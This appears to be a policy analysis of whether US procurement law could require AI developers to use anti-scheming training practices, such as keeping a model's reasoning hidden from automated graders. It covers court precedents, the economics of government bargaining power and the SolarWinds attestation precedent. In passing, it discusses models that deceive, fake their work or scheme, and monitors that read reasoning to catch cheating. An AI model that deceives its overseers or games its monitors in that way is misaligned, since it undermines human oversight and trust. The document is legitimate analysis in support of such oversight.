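An agency acting alone can decide what it needs and refuse to buy anything else, as long as it follows the rules on competition. A president who wants the same condition in every agency's contracts needs broader authority, and usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 (the Procurement Act). It lets the president set policies he considers necessary to carry out the Act, whose stated aim is an "economical and efficient" system of buying. A separate statute governs much defense purchasing and lacks similar wording, according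 to The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022). Executive orders therefore cite the Procurement Act even when they also cover defense contracts.

### The nexus test

The Act doesn't specify how directly a policy must serve economy and efficiency. The usual test comes from the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter had set voluntary limits on price and wage increases, including a 7% cap on yearly pay rises. He then denied contracts above $5 million to companies that ignored the limits, a policy that affected about $50 billion of purchases. Labour unions sued. They had a reasonable point, since a policy justified as economical would sometimes require the government to reject the lowest bidder.

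The court upheld the programme 6 to 3. It required a "sufficiently close nexus" between the president's policy and economical, efficient purchasing, and found one for two reasons. The government negotiated many of its contracts, so the limits would directly hold down the prices it paid. Slower inflation would also make later purchases cheaper. But the judges said they were not writing the president "a blank check", and stressed that the likely savings were important to their ruling.

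President Clinton lost the next major case because his order conflicted with a labour statute, not because it lacked a nexus. The 1995 order let the Secretary of Labor disqualify employers with federal contracts above $100,000 if they hired permanent replacements during a lawful strike. In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck the order down, holding that the National Labor Relations Act pre-empted it. Congress had meant to leave certain "economic weapons" to employers and unions, including hiring replacements, and the president could not use contracts to take that one away. When the government asked for a rehearing, the court recalled that the government had conceded that an order may not conflict with a prohibition in the labour statute or any other statute, according to the opinion published by FindLaw.

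The D.C. Circuit's *UAW–Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003) made the nexus test look very easy to pass. President George W. Bush had told contractors to post notices informing employees that they did not have to join a union or pay for activities unrelated to representation. His order claimed that better-informed workers are more productive. The judges admitted that one could argue "with a straight face" that the notices would have no effect or the opposite one, but found enough of a link under Kahn's "lenient standards". They also found no pre-emption, because the labour board had already decided that employers without such notices broke no rule. (The lawyer who argued the case for the government was Gregory Katsas, who wrote the 2026 ruling against Anthropic as a judge.)

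By that standard, a president could defend requiring blind graders fairly easily. The president might explain in the order that agencies can supervise a model more cheaply when its reasoning is a faithful record, and that a model that fakes its work costs money to investigate. This argument is at least as direct as the one about notices. Labour-law pre-emption would hardly come up, because a rule about what an automated grader reads doesn't affect bargaining, but it could if a president tried to control how developers deal with striking human raters.

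### Vaccines and wages

Courts outside Washington have become less willing to accept a president's efficiency arguments for purchasing conditions. In September 2021 President Biden required contractors to have their employees vaccinated against Covid-19, arguing that fewer sick workers meant fewer delays. Earlier that year he had ordered a $15 minimum wage for work on federal contracts, arguing that better pay improves productivity and reduces turnover. Both arguments resemble the one that succeeded in Chao, but the regional appeals courts split over them.

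| Ruling | Condition | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh Circuit, August 2022 | Vaccination | Against the president | The Act allows terms suited to particular projects, not a general health rule |
| Fifth Circuit, December 2022 | Vaccination | Against the president | So large a power needs clear words from Congress |
| Sixth Circuit, January 2023 | Vaccination | Against the president | The Act aims at efficient buying by the government, not at efficient contractors |
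| Ninth Circuit, April 2023 | Vaccination | For the president, but later vacated as moot | The nexus was close enough |
| Tenth Circuit, April 2024 | Minimum wage | For the president | Better pay could improve the services the government gets |
| Ninth Circuit, November 2024 | Minimum wage | Against the president | The Act's statement of purpose gives no power to set wages |
| Fifth Circuit, February 2025 | Minimum wage | For the president | The Act's text is broad, and wages are unlike private health decisions |

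The Supreme Court has not resolved the split. President Biden revoked the vaccine order in 2023 and President Trump revoked the wage order in 2025, so neither dispute is likely to return in the same form.

The Sixth Circuit's distinction would matter most for AI. If an order justified blind graders by saying they help a developer find its own training mistakes sooner, it would be relying on the contractor's efficiency, which the Sixth Circuit reads as outside the Act's concern. An order that tied the practice to the government's cost of supervising the models it buys would be easier to defend.

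The Fifth Circuit's vaccine ruling rested on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive branch needs clear permission from Congress before it uses an old and general statute to decide something of vast economic or political importance. A rule on one step of reinforcement learning seems too narrow to trigger the doctrine, but a presidential programme that set training methods for the whole AI industry might well do so.

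In the Tenth Circuit wage case, Judge Allison Eid dissented on the more drastic ground that the Act itself might be unconstitutional because it gives the president legislative power without proper limits. According to *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape*, hardly anyone in procurement was discussing that view a year earlier. If the Supreme Court adopted it, every order based on the Act could be struck down, whatever its terms on training.

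### Conditions on speech

The government doesn't have to buy from anyone, but it can't use a contract to control speech that the First Amendment protects. A term that tries to do so is an unconstitutional condition.

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county ended its arrangement with a trash hauler who had repeatedly criticised the county board. The Supreme Court held that contractors can sue when a government retaliates against them for such criticism, although judges must also weigh the government's interests as a customer. Anthropic makes the same kind of retaliation claim.

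*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerned a law that funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad only if each adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court said that the government may decide what its programme pays for but may not use the funding to control what a group says outside the programme. The required policy did this because a group that had adopted it could hardly express the opposite view in its other work.

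That division applies fairly well to models. An agency that demands neutral answers from its own chat assistant is deciding what it pays for, but if it demanded that the developer train the same political posture into the model it sells to newspapers, it would be setting conditions on something outside the purchase.

The latest test of the legal limits on purchasing conditions was a clause about diversity programmes. Executive Order 14398, of March 2026, bars contractors from "racially discriminatory DEI activities", which it defines as disparate treatment based on race or ethnicity. Agencies now apply it through FAR 52.222-90. Five organisations sued, and Democracy Forward argued on their behalf in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the order singled out speech by its content and imposed an unconstitutional condition.

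Judge Adam Abelson, of the federal district court in Maryland, refused on 14 October 2026 to block the executive order barring "racially discriminatory DEI activities". He read "disparate treatment", which the order uses to define those activities, as a settled term for intentional discrimination, which is already illegal (National Law Review, *Court Refuses to Block Executive Order Barring 'Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities'*, 2026). He found that the groups challenging the order had no protected interest in speech that anti-discrimination law forbids. He added that without the definition, the order "may very well have run afoul of the First Amendment".

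That defence would not be available for a clause on graders, because no federal statute forbids a grader from reading the chain of thought. Abelson held that the EO 14398 clause covers only work under the contract, and said that enforcement against conduct or speech outside the contract "may well be unconstitutional retaliation". The plaintiffs dropped their case two weeks later, citing this narrow reading and several concessions by the government, according to the National Law Review's *Plaintiffs Voluntarily Dismiss Challenge to EO 14398* (2026).

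Using the same scope for AI training would create a practical problem, because a developer has usually finished training a commercial model before an agency orders it. If a clause covered only "the performance of work under this contract", the phrase in FAR 52.222-90, the developer could reply that it did no training under the contract. The clause would instead have to describe the delivered model's training history.

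### Whether training choices are speech

All this assumes that training a model is a form of expression by the developer, which courts have not settled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to display as expression, much like a newspaper's choice of articles. It left open how far this extends to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

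Whether a training choice counts as speech probably depends on the choice. If a developer writes a document about the values it wants a model to hold and rewards answers that reflect them, a purchasing condition that rewrote those values would look a lot like editing someone else's publication. Withholding a text file from a grader, however, expresses nothing to anyone. Letting graders read the model's reasoning doesn't become speech just because the developer believes in supervising thought, since people have beliefs about most engineering decisions.

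A duty to report training facts compels the developer to speak. In Chao, the D.C. Circuit observed that employers already have to post many notices about rights and risks, though the plaintiffs there had brought no separate First Amendment claim. Courts generally tolerate a required statement of plain fact, such as "Graders had access in 8% of episodes," more readily than a required opinion. A rule requiring a developer to describe its own model as ideologically biased would be much harder to defend.

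### Public comment and class deviations

The ordinary rulemaking statute exempts government contracts. However, a separate procurement statute generally requires 60 days for public comment before a purchasing rule takes effect if the rule would significantly affect outsiders or impose significant costs on contractors. Agencies can shorten this period in urgent circumstances.

Less than a month after Trump signed Executive Order 14398, the FAR Council (2026), the officials who maintain the Federal Acquisition Regulation, told agencies to start using the new clause through class deviations. In *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations*, Koses (2026) instructed GSA staff to make every effort to add the clause to existing contracts by 24 July. If a contractor refused, the staff were to consider whether to terminate its contract.

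Nineteen states and the District of Columbia, which are federal contractors, have challenged this shortcut in *Maryland v. Hegseth*. They claim the FAR Council exceeded its authority and skipped the required comment period. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO*. Abelson did not decide the similar claims before him, so the question remains open. GSA's AI clause is a little safer because, although GSA also used a class deviation, it had asked for comments on its drafts.

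An earlier dispute shows that formal rulemaking can be slow and that deviations have limits. In February 2022 Biden ordered the use of project labour agreements, which set working terms for a whole construction project, on federal building work above $35 million. The FAR Council proposed a rule, took comments and issued the final text on 22 December 2023, according to the National Law Review. In February 2025 the Defense Department and GSA tried to drop the requirement through class deviations. A federal court in Washington ruled against them in May, according to the law firm NT Lakis. An agency can apparently use a deviation to carry out a presidential order, but not to avoid one still in force.

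Agencies would probably write better training conditions if they took public comment, even where the law doesn't require it. Most officials have never seen a reinforcement learning pipeline, and developers could tell them whether a phrase such as "automated grader" covers a program that counts the words in an answer.

### Competition and commercial products

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires agencies to seek full and open competition. A specification may restrict competition only as far as the agency's needs require or a law allows. A vendor that finds a specification too restrictive can file a bid protest, and the agency then has to explain why it needs the restriction.

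An executive order doesn't remove that duty. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2025) sided with construction firms that protested project labour agreements, because agencies had imposed the agreements even though their own market research showed harm to competition. The court remarked that executive orders on the subject had "ping-ponged" for thirty years. It later upheld a protest over a contract to scan tax filings. The agency had cited an order on digital payments to justify limiting competition, but according to the law firm Pillsbury, it had not adequately explained how the order made the purchase urgent.

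The Act allows requirements about design as well as function and performance, so an agency may specify a method. If four developers could supply a model but only one could show that its graders were blind, the other three would protest. The agency would need evidence that monitors work better on models trained with blind graders, a plan to use such a monitor, and a reason why testing the finished models would not be enough. Research so far only partly supports the first point.

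Another obstacle is a 1994 law that tells agencies to prefer commercial products where practicable. Koses lists this preference among the statutory requirements kept in the rewritten purchasing rules, and the budget office issued a memo in 2026 to increase commercial buying, according to Morgan Lewis' *Gov Con Update* (2026). When an agency buys a commercial product, the contract should, as far as practicable, contain only terms that carry out a law or executive order or that match customary commercial practice.

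An individual agency would struggle to show that blind graders are customary, since OpenAI announced its own guideline only in September 2026. A president could avoid this problem by issuing an executive order. The table of clauses for commercial purchases already includes one clause, FAR 52.222-90, with "EO" (executive order) listed as its source. That clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, including those that sell commercial products. A similar clause on training could in principle apply to a developer whose model is sold through a reseller, which GSA's final AI clause often fails to do.

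### Two ways to describe the same condition

A court's view of a condition against scheming would depend heavily on how it described the condition.

The government would describe a purchasing condition about training as a matter of product quality and security. An agency that gives a model access to its files needs to know whether the model might deceive it. Tests alone can't establish this, so the agency also asks how the model was trained. Similarly, a hospital can't open every packet of dressings to check that they are sterile, so the manufacturer's sterilisation method is the best evidence it can get.

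A developer would describe the same clause as regulation of its general business. It trains one model and sells it to millions of customers, most of whom have nothing to do with the government, so federal officials would be choosing a training method for all of them. The developer would argue that researchers still dispute the underlying question, that Congress has never addressed it, and that the promised savings are guesswork. Described this way, the clause resembles the vaccine order, in which the government used its contracts to pursue a general public goal.

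The government's description seems stronger if the agency runs the model with a monitor that reads its reasoning, and it gets much weaker if nobody at the agency ever looks at that reasoning. GSA's current clause entitles agencies only to a summary of a model's steps, and a developer could fairly ask why the government needs readable reasoning that it hasn't asked to see. The stated reasons for an order also matter, even if the clause is identical. An order that cited protecting humanity from AI would support the developer's description, while one that cited the cost of investigating deceptive software on federal networks would fit Kahn better.

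### Four conditions, from safest to weakest

| Condition | Likely authority | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The delivered model must have a certain property | An agency's ordinary power to specify what it needs | The threshold is higher than the agency needs |
| The vendor must provide a record of how the developer trained that model | The same power, or a presidential order | The request is unusual in commercial sales and exposes trade secrets |
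| The developer must have followed a certain practice when training that model | An agency's design requirement, or a presidential order with a nexus | Tests of the model would do, and the method is unsettled |
| The developer must follow the practice for every model it trains | A presidential order under the Procurement Act | The condition regulates conduct unrelated to the purchase |

The legally safest condition is one on a property of the delivered model, because it describes what the agency wants. An agency can set such a condition without the president, so the nexus test doesn't arise. If the agency requires that a monitor catch 90 percent of cheating, a vendor may argue that 80 percent is enough, but it can hardly deny that the agency may care about cheating.

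Requiring a record of training places a greater demand on the developer, which must show a customer part of its process. The agency can defend the request as a way to judge the product and can promise to keep the answers confidential. It should ask only about the model on offer. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* describes a 2011 draft order that would have made contractors disclose political contributions. The draft raised extra questions because it resembled legislation that Congress had considered but not enacted. A presidential order requiring general transparency from AI companies could raise the same questions if a similar bill had just failed.

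The two descriptions conflict when the government requires a practice for the delivered model. The D.C. Circuit would probably uphold such a requirement under Kahn and Chao. The outcome is much less certain in the Sixth and Ninth Circuits, so developers would have good reason to sue there. An individual agency might be more likely to succeed with a design requirement for one sensitive purchase, such as an AI agent that can change benefit records, because it could tie the practice to a specific risk and would not need to rely on presidential power.

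A condition that requires a developer to follow a practice for every model it trains is the hardest to defend in court, but it might survive a challenge. Carter's wage limits applied to whole companies, and Bush required contractors to post notices in all their facilities. The D.C. Circuit upheld both. A government lawyer could add that an agency may also buy the developer's next model, and that one consistent process is easier to check than two. However, courts in the vaccine cases were impatient with rules that go beyond the work the government pays for. If the practice shaped the model's output, the developer could also cite Alliance for Open Society. The developer's research models, which it may never sell, have no obvious connection to federal purchasing.

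The condition that would help other customers most is therefore also the one a court is most likely to strike down.

### What an act of Congress would change

A statute that required agencies to buy only models trained with blind graders would make the nexus test irrelevant, because the president would no longer depend on the Procurement Act. It would also resolve the major questions objection. Congress could create exceptions to the competition and commercial-product rules, specify how much public comment is required, and extend the duty to developers that sell through resellers. Congress has often attached social and economic programmes to federal purchasing, as the D.C. Circuit noted in Kahn.

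The First Amendment would still apply to a statute. In Alliance for Open Society, the Supreme Court struck down a condition that Congress itself had written, so a statute that dictated the opinions of every commercial model would be at serious risk of being struck down. A statute about graders would raise fewer First Amendment problems.

A statute would also be more durable, because repealing it would take an act of Congress, while a president can revoke an executive order alone. Presidents revoked the vaccine and wage orders within a few years, and a training run planned around an order could easily outlast it.

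Congress can also block a purchasing condition. On the day Clinton issued his strike-replacement order, Representative William Goodling introduced a bill to nullify it, according to the House Committee on Economic and Educational Opportunities' *House Report 104-163*. The bill had not become law when the court struck down the order in *Reich*. If Congress passed a national AI law that deliberately left training methods to developers, a later president who tried to set those methods through contracts would face the same kind of problem that Clinton did in *Reich*.

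## How much bargaining power government spending gives

A purchasing condition that courts uphold still binds only a developer that wants the contract. A shipyard that builds submarines has to accept the navy's terms or close, but frontier developers earn almost all of their money from customers other than the government, so they can decide whether a government contract is worth its conditions.

### What governments pay

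Reports of government AI deals usually give the ceiling, the most an agency may spend under an agreement. An obligation is money the agency has legally committed, and a payment is money that has reached the vendor. These amounts can differ greatly. When the Defense Department announced OpenAI's prototype agreement in June 2025, it gave a value of $200 million but obligated just under $2 million at signing.

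The best public figure for the share of a developer's revenue that comes from government is from Anthropic, whose stock market prospectus put government agency contracts at less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and about $35 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, so 1% would be $46 million for 2025 and about $350 million for the later period.

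The share would probably be higher if it included every sale that government money ultimately funds. An agency that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud pays Amazon, which then pays Anthropic. A defense firm that builds Claude into a system for sorting satellite images may look like any other business customer in Anthropic's accounts. Public spending records don't identify these sales either, because they generally list the contractor and not the developer of a model inside the product.

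If the Pentagon paid a full $200 million ceiling in a single year, that payment could be roughly compared with AI companies' run rates, meaning their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure that thezvi cites, which gives a run rate of about $67 billion. OpenAI reportedly told investors in October that its run rate had reached $50 billion and was projected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) attributes this claim to an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters.

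$200 million is about 0.3% of $65 to $70 billion. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, so even if the government had spent the full amount, the annual share would have been about half that.

The same ceiling was a much larger share of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, at more than 4%. Government spending on AI can therefore grow quickly while the government becomes a less important customer.

### A dollar per agency

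GSA also negotiates governmentwide prices directly with software companies, under a programme called OneGov. In August 2025 it announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1, and OpenAI's competitors made similar offers within weeks. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list last updated on 25 November 2026, shows that some of these offers remain, but OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes.

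| Developer | Opening price | Price in November 2026 | Who can buy now |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% off tokens until January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 | Federal agencies |
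| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 | Federal agencies |

The opening prices brought in almost no revenue. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people. Even at a dollar per person, the total would have been $3.4 million, or roughly 0.005% of Anthropic's current run rate.

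The newer deals could bring in substantial revenue, but they don't guarantee any. OpenAI's 27-month agreement has no minimum orders or spending commitment, according to GSA. Anthropic's deal has no minimum either, although the company estimated that the deal could save the government $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*.

That estimate allows a rough guess at future revenue. If the $1 billion comes entirely from the 40% discount over the life of the deal, Anthropic expects governments to use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at normal prices and pay $1.5 billion for it by January 2029. That would be about $670 million a year, or 1% of its current run rate. The guess relies on a vendor's forecast of demand that no agency has promised, and it includes spending by states and cities.

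### The developer's choice

A simple model shows how much a condition on training can cost before the developer prefers to lose the sale. It uses five quantities, all measured over a year:

- G is the government revenue at stake.
- R is the developer's total revenue.
- m is the margin, the share of government revenue left after the cost of serving those customers.
- c is the cost of the training practice, as a share of total revenue, if the developer uses it on all its models.
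- F is the cost of making a separate government version that follows the practice.

The developer can change all its models, which leaves it with mG − cR. It can make a separate version, which leaves it with mG − F. Or it can decline the contract, in which case it earns nothing from the contract and doesn't pay for the practice.

Changing every model therefore pays only if the practice costs less than the government business earns (c < m × G/R) and less than a separate version would (cR < F).

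With a margin of 0.5 and a government share of 0.3%, c must be below 0.15%, or about $100 million a year for a developer with Anthropic's run rate. The table uses those figures to compare some invented costs.

| Cost of changing all models | Cost of a separate version | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $50 million | Change all models and keep $80 million |
| $670 million | $50 million | Make a separate version and keep $50 million |
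| $670 million | $300 million | Decline |

A limit of $100 million is small compared with a frontier developer's other costs. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. At that pace, a practice that raised those costs by 1% would exceed the limit, adding about $180 million a year. Delay is also expensive, because at a 50% margin Anthropic earns about as much from all its customers in a day as it would from the whole $200 million contract.

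Keeping the chain of thought away from graders could still cost less than the limit. If it took ten engineers who each cost $1 million a year, it would cost 0.015% of revenue, a tenth of the limit. But if it made the model slightly worse at a task that commercial customers care about, and those customers spent 0.3% less as a result, the lost profit would cancel out the entire margin on government sales.

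A margin of 0.5 is reasonable for ordinary sales. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter, before the prospectus became public. Using 44% would lower the limit on c to 0.13%. The 11% adjusted operating margin that Bloomberg reported for the third quarter would be the wrong figure to use, because it also reflects research and other costs that Anthropic would have without any government customers.

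But the OneGov discounts make the margin much thinner. Suppose a token normally sells for $1.00 and costs 56 cents to supply, in line with PitchBook's estimate. After a 40% discount the government pays 60 cents, which leaves 4 cents, a margin of about 7%. The limit on c then falls to 0.02%, or about $13 million a year. At OpenAI's 50% discount, a developer with the same costs would lose 6 cents per token. The cost of serving agencies may differ from the average, but a vendor selling at a very low price has less to lose by refusing the government's other terms.

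### When a separate version is cheaper

Whether the model's second requirement is met, that changing everything must cost less than F, depends on which part of training the condition concerns. If it concerns post-training, a developer can make a separate version for the government by reusing the pre-trained weights and repeating only the post-training, with different graders, examples or rewards. But if the condition concerns pre-training data, the developer would have to train a second model from the beginning.

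Developers shape most of the behaviour relevant to scheming during post-training, but they can also most easily make a different version for the government at that stage. A condition on post-training may therefore leave the commercial model unchanged. A condition on pre-training would more often force the developer to either change the commercial model or decline the sale. If that condition were expensive to meet, a developer with only 0.3% of its revenue at stake would decline.

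The cost of a separate government version has been rising as developers use more reinforcement learning. Developers would also have to test that version, and either repeat the work for each new commercial model or leave agencies with an older one. The government version would need its own computing capacity, because a server loaded with one model's weights can't answer requests for another.

Developers already bear some of these costs. MeriTalk reports that Claude for Government became generally available on 30 September 2026 with FedRAMP High authorisation. FedRAMP is the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, and its High level covers sensitive but unclassified work. Nextgov's *GSA inks OneGov deal with Grok AI* (2025) reports that xAI's agreement gave agencies a way to move Grok to higher FedRAMP and Defense Department security levels for custom work. Google also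 sells a government product, Gemini for Government.

These products show that developers will build separate government services, but they are weaker evidence of separate training. Much of the difference is in who can access the servers and how the vendor protects them, and a developer can run the same weights on government and commercial servers. Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, is a better example of separate training. When Anthropic announced the models in June 2025, it said they refused less often when working with classified material, which suggests that it had changed their post-training as well as their hosting.

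A developer that already runs a protected government service pays less for a separate version because it has the servers and security approvals in place. The additional expense is mainly a second round of post-training, testing and upkeep.

### What the ratio leaves out

The share of a developer's revenue that comes directly from government understates the pressure on it when other companies must follow the government's lead. In March 2026, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of that year's revenue from Defense Department work alone might be at risk. He thought the government's actions could cost the whole business "multiple billions", after allowing for how likely each customer was to read the Pentagon's ban broadly. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes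 both estimates.

Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion if fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's. A $3 billion loss would be 6% of that. In the model, with a 50% margin, avoiding that loss would justify a practice costing up to 3% of revenue, twenty times the earlier limit. But the $3 billion figure is for exclusion from the defense supply chain, which an agency cannot impose simply by buying from a competitor. Rao also made the estimate for a lawsuit in which larger losses helped his employer, although he gave it in a court filing.

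There is some evidence that the pressure spreads. The National Law Review reports that companies throughout the defense industry have been asked to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, which gives them another reason to drop Claude everywhere.

Access to classified work may also be worth more to a developer than the immediate revenue it brings. The developer learns what military users need, gets staff cleared, and becomes the familiar choice for later contracts. If it refuses the government's conditions, a competitor that accepts them gets those advantages instead. The Pentagon has tried to avoid giving them to a single company. According to Fortune (2026), it claimed in June 2026 to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and said it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider".

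A developer's reputation with other customers also affects the government's bargaining power. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Prospectuses list many possible risks, so the warning isn't a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible. For example, a bank choosing a model for the next five years might avoid a developer that could lose access to some of the bank's own suppliers.

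The government's share could rise. In an announcement carried by MeriTalk, Anthropic said that weekly users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February and that use in civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year. Anthropic's total revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. Government use may therefore be growing faster than the rest of the business, though revenue may not grow as fast as use, especially when access costs a dollar.

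The nominal prices suggest that developers value government customers for more than current income. GSA counted about $1.4 billion in savings from its AI agreements by the time it announced OpenAI's new deal. Agencies would surely have bought less at full price, so the companies gave up less than that in sales. But they still paid to serve a very large number of people almost for free, presumably because they expected some of those people to become hard for competitors to win over.

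Governments can also combine their demand. The new OpenAI and Anthropic deals cover states, cities and tribes, and about 500 American government organisations already use Claude. If federal agencies, states and allied governments together supplied 3% of a developer's revenue and all asked for the same practice, the limit on c would rise from 0.15% to 1.5%. They would first have to agree on the wording, which GSA and the Pentagon have not managed even for the neutrality of a model's answers.

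### Who depends on whom

Bargaining power also depends on how easily the buyer can leave. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argues that the promotional prices have weakened the government's bargaining position because employees build projects and habits around a particular assistant, and switching disrupts them. In her view, agencies should have used the period of low prices to secure better terms because, as FedScoop quotes her, "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal".

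The move from $1 offers to metered prices fits her argument, although the discounts of 40% and 50% show that agencies still had some bargaining power. The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026), citing Nextgov, reports that the Department of Health and Human Services announced in October that it intended to award a contract for Claude without competition. This suggests dependence, because an agency that has declared only one product suitable can hardly threaten to buy another.

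The Pentagon's experience, however, suggests that a determined buyer can switch suppliers. If its claim is accurate, it moved most of its AI work to other suppliers in less than four months, during a war. It had strong reasons to switch and could order its staff to cooperate, so civilian agencies might be slower. It is less clear that a buyer would switch over a training practice its employees can't see. They would notice losing a better model, but not what a grader read during training six months earlier.

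### What happened to Anthropic

The exclusion of Anthropic is a rare test of these ideas, because a very large buyer carried out its threat. Anthropic refused a contract term that would have required almost no computing or engineering work. The model above would have predicted that it would accept. It held to its two exceptions even though its finance chief thought billions of dollars were at risk. A developer may, on principle, refuse a condition that is easy to meet, and for similar reasons it may adopt an expensive safety practice that no customer pays for.

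The company then grew very quickly. Its third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than its second-quarter revenue, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $4.7 billion for the first, near the end of which the exclusion began. In November Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls this the biggest initial public offering in history. According to The Paypers, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue.

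Investors evidently didn't think that losing the Pentagon's business would ruin Anthropic. This is good evidence that direct defense sales gave the government little financial power over the company. It is much weaker evidence about Rao's larger estimate, because the measures he feared most never fully took effect. The California court blocked them less than a month after they began, and civilian agencies kept buying Claude. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* describes the company's relations with officials outside the Pentagon as apparently solid.

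Nobody knows how much Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but thezvi attributes this to unpopular models, stronger competition, customers' concerns about data retention and possibly seasonal effects. Even a loss of $1 billion would be hard to detect in a quarter when revenue rose by $5 billion.

The government affected Anthropic's whole business more directly in June, when the Commerce Department placed worldwide export restrictions on two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, and the department later lifted the restrictions. A developer that has been through this may accept an unprofitable purchasing condition to stay on good terms with officials who hold other powers. That pressure comes from the government's role as a regulator and would exist even if agencies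 bought nothing.

### When the government was the main buyer

The American government had more bargaining power in the early market for integrated circuits, where it was the main buyer. These chips, which put several electronic components on one piece of silicon, were expensive in the early 1960s, and few private companies wanted them. The economist John Tilton, in his 1971 study of the semiconductor industry, estimated that the government accounted for all sales in 1962 and 72% in 1965. Two of the largest programmes using the chips were the guidance computers for the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman II missile.

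With a government share of 100% and a margin of 0.5, a manufacturer in the model would accept a practice costing up to half its revenue. It would also have no reason to make a separate government version, because it would have no commercial version to protect. The engineers in charge of Apollo's computer could insist on a single standard circuit, strict tests, and the rejection of whole batches when samples failed. Suppliers had a strong incentive to improve their production to meet those demands.

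The government's early purchases helped create a commercial market for circuits, and its bargaining power declined as that market grew. By Tilton's figures, the average price of a circuit fell from $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968, and the government's share of sales fell to 37%.

Frontier AI companies, by contrast, sold chat assistants and coding tools to millions of private customers before the Pentagon signed its large agreements, so the government was never the only serious buyer. It can still pay for the process it wants, as the Apollo programme did. But if a practice cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue, the government would have to pay about $670 million a year to cover it, more than three times the ceiling of the entire Pentagon agreement. That amount would rise as Anthropic sold more to other customers.

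## Secure-software attestation as a precedent for conditions on process

The closest federal precedent for a condition on how developers train AI models is probably a 2022 US government attempt to influence how companies make ordinary commercial software. The government told agencies to use a product only if the producer had signed a statement about how it develops software. Most of these companies sell mainly to private customers, whereas Apollo's engineers could dictate how suppliers made their circuits because hardly anyone else was buying them.

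The policy followed an attack that customers could hardly have caught by testing the finished product. By September 2019 intruders had got into the systems of SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network-management software, and in early 2020 they hid their own code in an update. Federal agencies and many companies installed the update, which carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. Checking the signature confirmed that the update came from SolarWinds but could not reveal that someone had tampered with it during production. Buyers of a frontier model face a similar problem, because the model can pass every acceptance test and still have an unwanted disposition from training.

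### First a standard, then a duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021. Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software Supply Chain* describes it as a direct response to SolarWinds and similar incidents. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2021), set out three steps:

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's technical standards agency, would consult industry and academics and publish guidance on secure development.
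2. OMB would require agencies to follow that guidance for the software they buy.
3. The FAR Council would consider a standard contract clause requiring suppliers to comply and to attest that they do. Agencies would then remove products that fell short from the large catalogue contracts.

NIST finished its part within nine months, helped by an early version of its Secure Software Development Framework published in April 2020. It issued the version for agencies, Special Publication 800-218, on 4 February 2022 after working with the private sector, according to OMB (2022). The framework breaks secure development into numbered tasks, so a buyer and a seller can refer to the same one. Task PO.5.1, for example, is to separate and protect the environments where a company develops and builds software.

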